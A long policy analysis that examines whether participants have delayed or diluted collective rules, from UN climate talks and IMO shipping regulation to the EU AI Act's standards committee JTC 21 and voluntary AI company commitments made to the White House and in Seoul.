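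Espinosa's approach may also work best against countries without strong allies. Since 2009 chairs have overruled Bolivia and Nicaragua, and they overruled Russia when it had only two supporters but not when the United States and Saudi Arabia were on its side. This is not a firm rule, since the oil exporters who objected in the 1990s had one another as allies and still lost, and the texts differed in importance. But a chair who will need the largest members' cooperation next year has a reason to avoid overruling them.

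The IPCC found a milder solution in 2018, during the approval of its report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia and Egypt held up a paragraph for hours because it referred to countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. According to E&E News, Saudi Arabia relented only when it became clear that the summary would go ahead with a footnote naming it as the objector. The panel then recorded the objections in the meeting's report. It still weakened the text, replacing the reference to the pledges in the final summary with a vague phrase about "nationally stated mitigation ambition".

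### When the ambitious side blocks

The dispute over fossil fuels dominated the next two summits. At the 2025 COP in Belém, Brazil, a growing number of countries wanted a roadmap for moving away from them. Producing countries prevented any substantive progress, according to *The limits of multilateral climate policy*, an analysis by the German research institute SWP (2026). ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025) reports that a Saudi delegate threatened to collapse the consensus if the text targeted the country's oil industry. ADHRB campaigns on human rights in the Gulf and is hardly a neutral source, but the threat would fit what Saudi delegates had said openly in Baku.

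At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, countries seeking stronger action used the veto. The presidency proposed a closing "pact" with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Unlike Espinosa, the conference president, Murat Kurum, did not try to override the objections. He told delegates that they had not adopted the decisions because some countries objected, according to Yang's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026).

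Accounts differ on whether this was obstruction. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its faults. The EU was not a spoiler under the definition used here, because it wanted a stronger text, but it acted as a spoiler would, with the same immediate result.

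The episode also complicates the usual remedy of adopting a voting rule. According to Chatterjee and Kung, more than 100 countries belonged to groups that opposed the fossil-fuel wording, so it could not have won a two-thirds vote. The weak pact might have won one, over European objections. Depledge and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of seven-eighths to sideline a tiny minority, but if everyone voted, about 25 countries could still block a decision, and the EU has 27 members. Voting would make it harder for two or three countries to hold up everyone else, but it would not reliably produce stronger texts. The countries at Antalya also failed to finish the agenda item on how they take decisions, and it moved to the next session.

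### A shipping deal that a vote postponed

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a voting rule. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for ships, which produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. The framework set two target levels for cleaner fuel. Ships that missed the targets would have to pay into a fund to help developing countries.

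The members met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework formally. They voted instead to postpone the decision for a year, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) confirms. The vote was 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Adoption would have needed two-thirds of the votes, but postponement needed only a simple majority, so opponents could delay the framework without having to defeat it on its merits. SWP attributes the outcome to the United States and Saudi Arabia, but 57 countries voted for the delay, and some of them may have had honest doubts about the cost.

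The framework initially held up during the extra year. In September 2026 it came through another round of talks largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In November a working group met to prepare for adoption, and most countries that spoke still backed the original design. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and summarised them, but some countries objected to formally recognising the summary, and the meeting ended without an agreed text (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*). Several delegations also argued that mandatory payments fell outside the relevant treaty. Saudi Arabia has long argued similarly in the climate talks that the UNFCCC is not an energy treaty.

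The IMO's environment committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and never put the framework to a vote. It approved an outline that will be the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how the outline differs from the framework:

- One curve of targets replaces two. It splits into two later, but the outline doesn't give a date or the new targets.
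- Companies could invest in cleaner-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on money they owe for missing a target. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
- The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

This is both dilution and delay, and it happened even though most parties still supported the original. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification the rules would need. He has a point, since governments have to enforce whatever they adopt. But his reasoning also means that a minority able to obstruct those later steps can get concessions now, whatever the voting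 rule. Hovi and Sprinz found the same reluctance to vote in other environmental agreements.

Negotiators will return to the subject in April 2027, and Dominguez has said they will work from the new text. Tonga complained that the outline merely put off the main disputes until then. Supporters of the old framework now have to win back provisions that members had already approved.

### Threatening to leave

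A member of a voluntary group may gain as much by threatening to leave as Saudi Arabia does by staying in the climate talks. Banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with UN backing in April 2021, and it asked members to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. In 2022 Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that set minimum criteria for such alliances, tightened its expectations on fossil fuels. Several large US banks considered leaving the alliance because they feared legal trouble, according to press reports at the time. Race to Zero softened its wording that September. In October the umbrella organisation for the financial alliances stopped requiring them to work with Race to Zero.

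The concessions kept the alliance together for about two years. The six largest US banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 the alliance's members voted to loosen its commitment to the 1.5°C limit, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

None of this shows that any bank joined to weaken the alliance. Republican politicians in the United States had accused the banks of breaking competition law by agreeing on climate targets together, and the departures began a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. If politics at home drove the banks out, changing the terms was unlikely to keep them. The organisers weakened the terms for these banks but did not keep them as members.

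### How far companies resemble states

A company cannot veto an ISO standard the way Saudi Arabia can veto a COP decision. If standards talks fail, a legislature can still regulate the company, whereas no authority can impose rules on the states in a climate negotiation. The banking alliance is a closer parallel to voluntary AI commitments, which a large developer can refuse to sign or later abandon.

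Governments also have a stronger claim to be heard than companies do. Saudi negotiators speak for a population whose living standards depend on oil, and a fair agreement would have to address that. An AI developer that expects a testing rule to reduce its profits has a weaker case for being accommodated. It probably also has less at stake, since few safety standards would threaten half of its income, so it may give up sooner.

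Companies do not always want weaker rules than governments do. After the December 2026 shipping talks, the shipowners' association complained that countries had failed to agree. Its secretary general said that "a global industry needs global rules" (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). He wanted one measure to replace the separate carbon prices that ships might otherwise pay in different places. Large AI developers could have a similar reason to support a common standard if the alternative were a different test in every country.

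Similar evidence would also be hard to gather on AI committees and consortia. Researchers could count Saudi interventions only because independent reporters attend the open meetings and publish a summary of who said what. Most AI committees and consortia have no such observers.

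## Have members slowed or weakened Europe's AI standards?

JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, keeps its working documents confidential, but its delays are public. Outsiders know less about whether members weakened the drafts, and very little about what any member intended.

### How late the standards are

The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026.

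| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures |
| June 2026 | The EU postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears in the Official Journal |

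The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. JTC 21 was still developing the rest, which cover subjects including risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (how a company proves that its system meets the rules). A company can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for requirements such as human oversight.

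By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers to a code of practice instead.

The EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval at the end of June. Duties on high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

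By postponing the duties, the EU in effect agreed to wait for the standards. The hypothetical company in the earlier example, which saves $2 million a month, would gain $32 million from a 16-month postponement. But every provider of a high-risk system got the same extra time, whether or not it had a seat on the committee.

The original timetable was also so optimistic that even a committee with no obstructive members would probably have missed the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC had 23 months, whereas ISO allows its own committees 36 months to reach a final vote, and the average internet standard in Simcoe's data took about 25 months to reach consensus. For the first 14 of those 23 months, JTC 21 was writing standards for a law whose wording could still change.

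The timetable doesn't explain everything, though. By October 2026, 41 months after the request, JTC 21 had finished only one of the standards the Commission needed.

### Who sits on the committee

The charge that companies dominate JTC 21 comes mainly from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the campaign group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whose involvement other members mentioned in posts, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages.

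Of the 143 people they found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says there are more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the business share would be between 39%, if the search missed only people from outside business, and 68%, if it missed only business members. A consultant looking for clients surely has more reason to advertise their role than a civil servant does, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason why one kind of member would do so more than another.

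The Commission has also given two different accounts of who JTC 21's experts are. In January 2025 it accepted that most came from industry. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025, but did not say how many people had answered.

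These results may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". If the 24 consultants are not counted as business, the business share of the 143 falls to 38%. Which figure is better depends on who pays the consultants, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly.

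Neither figure supports the stronger claim that a few American technology companies control the committee by numbers alone. Of the 54 corporate members, more than half worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US companies, the same number as came from civil society.

Large companies may still have influence out of proportion to their numbers. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees and repeat its position in each. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to share a line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from one company defend each other's comments on behalf of different countries. Participants hear only a speaker's name and country,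 so a convenor judging consensus could mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

This coordination doesn't prove obstruction, since the company could use the same tactic to speed up a standard it liked. The tactic also matters more in a small group. An official on one national AI committee said about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

Companies can also influence standards through national votes. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can help shape it beforehand.

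There is also some evidence on the other side. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation representing smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important standards in the request. The convenor of a working group has considerable power over what counts as consensus. Large companies may still have got their way in this group, but they have not chaired it.

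### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The best documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An anonymous expert who sits on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, described a big push "from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

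ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define "risk" differently. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation. Suppose a company's hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, and fixing it would delay the launch by six months. Under the Act, the company has to reduce the harm to applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001's definition, sales lost to the delay are also a risk, and the company could weigh them against that harm.

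Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, raised the further objection that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products, and a well-run company can still sell a discriminatory system.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through the subject line by line, following the international text except where European law required otherwise. By then the argument had delayed the start of the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act.

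Adopting the international text unchanged would have diluted the requirement, but the attempt failed. It is much less clear that its supporters acted in bad faith, because CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and the IEC give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market needs. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards. A company that sells in 50 countries also has an obvious reason to want one management system instead of two, so Microsoft could easily have asked for this in good faith.

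The companies are not solely to blame for the lost year either. The dispute lasted because some experts pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 and others would not accept it. The critics were right about the text, and if they had given in, JTC 21 would have finished sooner with a standard that the Commission could not cite. Quality management was the first subject to reach the Official Journal despite its late start, so this dispute cannot be the main reason the other standards are even later.

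### Did members weaken the drafts?

The push for ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest known attempt to give Europe a weaker text. Beyond it, the evidence of dilution is indirect.

Some weak wording may have entered the drafts from international standards. ISO and IEC standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a provider that "should" test for bias can skip the test. Only requirements can support a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The expert on both committees said that lobbying by technology companies had often limited the international texts to recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

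JTC 21's autumn 2024 progress chart showed that more than a third of its planned standards closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six were company employees. A European standard could therefore be weak even if nobody weakened the European draft, because members had already settled the wording at SC 42, where fewer civil society groups can afford to take part. But only a comparison of the drafts would show what the editors did.

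Another possible weakness is a focus on procedure instead of results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, gave the example of a standard that requires a company to follow a set number of steps to find and address bias in its data. The company can complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Hallensleben agreed that process-focused standards make it harder to enforce an outcome, but called this a general tendency of standards bodies. Such standards suit companies that want light rules, but engineers might well write them even without pressure from those companies.

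About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They checked, among other things, whether the wording left room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. Vague requirements could come from a member trying to dilute a draft or from a committee that had not finished its work. The Commission did not attribute any of the problems to particular members.

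Confidentiality prevents outsiders from tracing changes to European standards as they can with the IPCC's climate summaries, where anyone can see which words were removed. Outsiders can compare the draft released for public enquiry with the published standard, but much of the bargaining happens before the enquiry. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, and the two organisations' code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another.

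The Commission cited EN 18286 after refusing to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the same purpose, which is some evidence that EN 18286 was not seriously weakened. But after two missed deadlines, the Commission badly needed a standard it could cite. A detailed comparison of the two texts would be better evidence.

### Deliberate delay or a difficult job?

Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large technology companies were deliberately delaying JTC 21 because they preferred to do the work at ISO. Delay could plausibly serve that preference, since a European committee that is running out of time has more reason to adopt a finished international text. The European standards could then be weakened even if the first attempt to use that text had failed. But the interviewees only suspected this motive, and the investigation produced no message or instruction from a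 company to support it.

Adam Leon Smith, an independent expert who led work on some of the AI Act standards, called the accusation an "oversimplification". He mainly blamed the complexity of the work, such as the need to protect fundamental rights while staying in line with international standards (Bertuzzi, 2025, *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns*).

In a blog post about the delay, Smith added that standards bodies had limited resources and that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Commission was also asking for standards on subjects that had no established technical practice.

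The last point is persuasive. European product standards have traditionally covered things a laboratory can measure against a limit, such as the flammability of a toy. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. No laboratory test can determine how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants, so even experts who all wanted a strict standard could spend months arguing about it.

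Smith also pointed to delays elsewhere. The revision of Europe's main cement standard had gone on for more than a decade, which frustrated the cement industry. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, and nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. Standards for medical devices and machinery also had problems. If European standards are often late, JTC 21's lateness is weak evidence that anyone obstructed it. But the examples don't rule out obstruction, and nobody has shown that the other committees were free of it.

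Neither side is neutral. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and Smith had helped to lead work that was late, so he had some reason to blame complexity. But they agree that the need to reconcile the AI Act with international standards slowed the committee. Smith gave it as his example of complexity, and it was also the subject of the fight over ISO/IEC 42001. They disagree about whether companies exploited the problem.

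It is also uncertain whether delay would have benefited a company at the time. A company that set out to stall JTC 21 in 2023 could not have known that the EU would postpone the high-risk duties. If lawmakers had kept to August 2026, the company would have faced those duties without harmonised standards, and, as Smith explains, proving compliance would have been more complicated and expensive. A large company with many lawyers could have handled that better than a small one, and might even have gained an advantage over smaller competitors, but stalling would still have been a considerable risk. The incentive to delay grew in 2025, when talk of postponing the Act spread.

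The public evidence is therefore much weaker than Philip Morris's internal files or the Saudi delegates' open refusals. Companies very probably contributed to the delay by pressing for texts that suited them. Some of them may have wanted the delay itself, but so far that is only a suspicion held by their opponents in the debate.

### Finishing the drafts without consensus

At JTC 21's May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, Norway, which had more than 160 participants, Commission officials stressed the urgency of delivering on time, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI standard setters told to step up, while progress is acknowledged* that the Commission also told members to take responsibility for the late work, though it acknowledged significant progress on several standards.

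At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which rank above JTC 21, told the committee to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives a target of the last quarter of 2026.

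| Stage | Usual procedure | Under the October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group agrees the text by consensus | A small group finishes six drafts, then sends them to the working groups for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | No change |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee deals with them before the final vote | They wait for the next version if there is no final vote |
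| Final vote | National bodies vote again | None if the enquiry result is positive |

Within days, people leading work on several of the standards objected in a letter asking CEN and CENELEC to restore consensus, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They said that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standards work. CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to get the standards out on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

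The project leaders are unlikely to have been obstructing the standards, since their job was to finish them. They had a personal stake, because the boards were taking work away from them, but they were also well placed to know what the working groups would lose.

The measures removed the easiest way to stall. A member could no longer hold up one of the six drafts by raising repeated objections in a working group. To stop a draft, the member would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote against it at the enquiry.

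The same change hurt organisations that can take part in discussions but not vote. The EU funds four such bodies to represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental groups in standards work. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups by arguing for protections of fundamental rights. The October measures reduced the power of the working groups but kept the votes of national bodies, whose AI committees often have an industry majority, so the measures were poorly suited to limiting the influence of large companies.

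Much also depends on who joined the drafting group. CEN and CENELEC said it would consist of experts who were already active, and large companies can most easily afford to keep people active. One expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. A group of five or six could write a much better text than a crowded committee, but it could also let one company's expert settle wording that many people would otherwise have checked.

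Putting off comments until the next version is riskier still. Suppose an engineer notices during the enquiry that a proposed bias test passes systems it should fail. The committee could usually correct the test before the final vote, but under the October measures the draft could go straight to publication if enough national bodies had approved it. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty test while JTC 21 worked on a replacement. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but only if its reviewers recognised the flaw and were willing to accept more delay.

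CEN and CENELEC had reasons for taking this risk. They consulted the four EU-funded bodies beforehand, working groups could still comment, and the enquiry remained open to everyone. A standard with some faults may also protect people better than none, especially if the committee starts revising it immediately, as CEN and CENELEC promised.

The first year's results are a rough test of the obstruction theory. If members had mainly been stalling the six drafts in the working groups, taking the drafts away from those groups should have sped them up considerably, but JTC 21 had still not completed them a year later. This favours Smith's view that the work itself is hard, but only slightly, because an enquiry takes months and the target date had not yet passed. EN 18286 is little help in judging the measures, because its draft was only weeks from public enquiry when the boards acted and would probably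 have been first anyway.

The measures reduced scrutiny by limiting everyone's chance to object. Nobody has established that any of the objectors were obstructing, so it is unclear whether the measures also reduced obstruction.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

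The Commission's reply in February 2026 showed that it knew little about the committee's members. Its officials can use the committee's online platform, but the platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

The Commission defended the secrecy partly on legal grounds. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are different, since a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the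 Court had not decided whether the public interest extended to minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needed. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but requiring members to disclose them would not exclude anybody. The IEEE required everyone in its 802.20 group to name their employer and sponsors, and the companies kept taking part.

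Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

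Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so the finding is not evidence for or against any company on the committee. It does support the view that a diluted standard would have to pass a real check before gaining legal force, though that check does little to prevent delay.

The Commission had proposed wider changes to European standardisation that October. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) says they would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. Achieving those aims would not by itself show the public who pays the people writing the AI standards.

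## Have companies weakened frontier AI commitments by taking part in them?

The Commission has to accept European standards before they carry legal weight. Most voluntary commitments face no such check, so a company can sign one and do very little without first weakening the text. Two studies of American environmental programmes looked at whether members did this, and which ones. Both used years of emissions data for members and non-members, and nobody has comparable data for AI safety.

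### The companies that joined Responsible Care

The US chemical industry started Responsible Care in October 1989 because its reputation had collapsed. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. The industry's trade association made every member adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to reduce pollution but let it decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the grades. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

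King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical companies and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each toxic chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release:

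relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for that size, branch and year

Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they worked in dirtier branches of the industry. They also tended to have higher relative emissions when the programme began, and afterwards they improved slightly more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The safe conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement, and it may not have slowed it either.

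A programme like this can attract poor performers if nobody checks whether members follow its codes, a problem economists call adverse selection. In an invented example, membership saves a clean company $1 million a year in lawsuits and bad publicity, and saves a dirty one $3 million. Following the codes costs the clean company $0.5 million, because it already does most of what they require, but costs the dirty one $5 million. If somebody checks, the clean company gains $0.5 million by joining, while the dirty one would lose $2 million and stays out. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, do nothing and keep the $3 million.

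None of this shows that anyone joined in bad faith. Dirty companies also have the most to learn from other members, and King and Lenox accept that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. They found no later rush of dirty companies into the programme. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in that decline, possibly because campaigners stopped watching the members.

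The industry later tightened the programme. Responding to the research, it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

Electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge with the US Department of Energy in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable limits on greenhouse gases. The president of the main trade association said openly that utilities would continue such programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". Each utility chose its own target, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave whenever it liked.

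Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two had joined the programme at its official launch in March 1995, 21 joined over the next few years and 49 never did. They first estimated what made a utility likely to join early, late or not at all, then used those likelihoods to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. This reduces the risk of crediting the programme with cuts that its members would have made anyway.

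Members as a whole did no better than non-members at cutting emissions. Early joiners did cut theirs significantly more, by an estimated 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for all members, but late joiners were no different from utilities that stayed out. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because in the worked example behind the 14.1%, a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a cut of about 70%.

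Late joiners had invested even less in pollution controls than non-members. They also had a reason to join without planning to change, because staying out had begun to look bad. Nine months after the launch, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

The companies that joined the programme early had helped to write its weak terms, but they also cut their emissions. Those that joined late did little, though they had no part in the drafting. Weak terms and weak compliance can therefore come from different members, so neither should be inferred from the other.

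Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners put up with the others because they needed everyone's name on the list. This fits experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which voluntary programmes reduced demand for a law most when the whole industry had joined.

### The White House pledges of 2023

An AI commitment can also have little effect even if no participant diluted it. The text may be vague from the start. A company may break its promise, or keep it only by rewriting the internal policy the promise depends on. To show that a participant diluted the text, an outsider needs at least two drafts and some evidence of who wanted the change.

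Only the final text is available for the first major AI pledges. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish what their models could and could not do.

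The pledges had no deadlines. The companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Some of the pledges involved outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing, according to KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards*. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reported that officials had consulted technology leaders on the terms and that the companies may already have been following most of them.

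Some of the wording is very loose. For example, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. A company may have asked for the word "generally", but an official could just as easily have written it in a hurry.

The one change that outsiders can trace strengthened the commitments. The July pledges covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then available. A company well behind the leaders could have signed and then released several models without the pledges covering any of them. When the September group joined, the White House changed the pledges to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. That made little difference to the leaders but brought in more models from companies behind them.

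#### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the pledge described. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

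The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| When they signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

The gap between the first two groups probably has more to do with the kind of company than with the date, although it resembles what happened in the Climate Challenge. Six of the seven July signers were large model developers that belonged to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Several September signers developed few models or none, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues also think the pledges fitted the first group's business better.

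The scoring also helped companies to which a pledge did not apply. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet each received all four points for labelling such material, the same as Apple's total score.

The results for model weight security were especially poor. At least ten companies scored zero. The average is 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the first and full marks in the second. But companies have good reason not to publish their security details, and a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise.

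Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish their safety evaluations. Only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for doing so. The other 11 scores are the closest the study comes to showing broken promises, although the pledge required reports only for sufficiently powerful models.

Companies also claimed credit that the scorers did not give them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Because there was no agreed test of compliance, Meta could honestly believe that it had kept the commitment.

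The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because the study includes only companies that signed and has no measurements from before July 2023. A high score may only mean that a company was already doing what it pledged and wrote it down.

### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the White House signers were also among the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

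Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The company had to define the level at which a model's risks would become unacceptable and explain how it would stay below that level. The UK government announced that, in extreme cases, signers would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not "sufficiently" mitigate.

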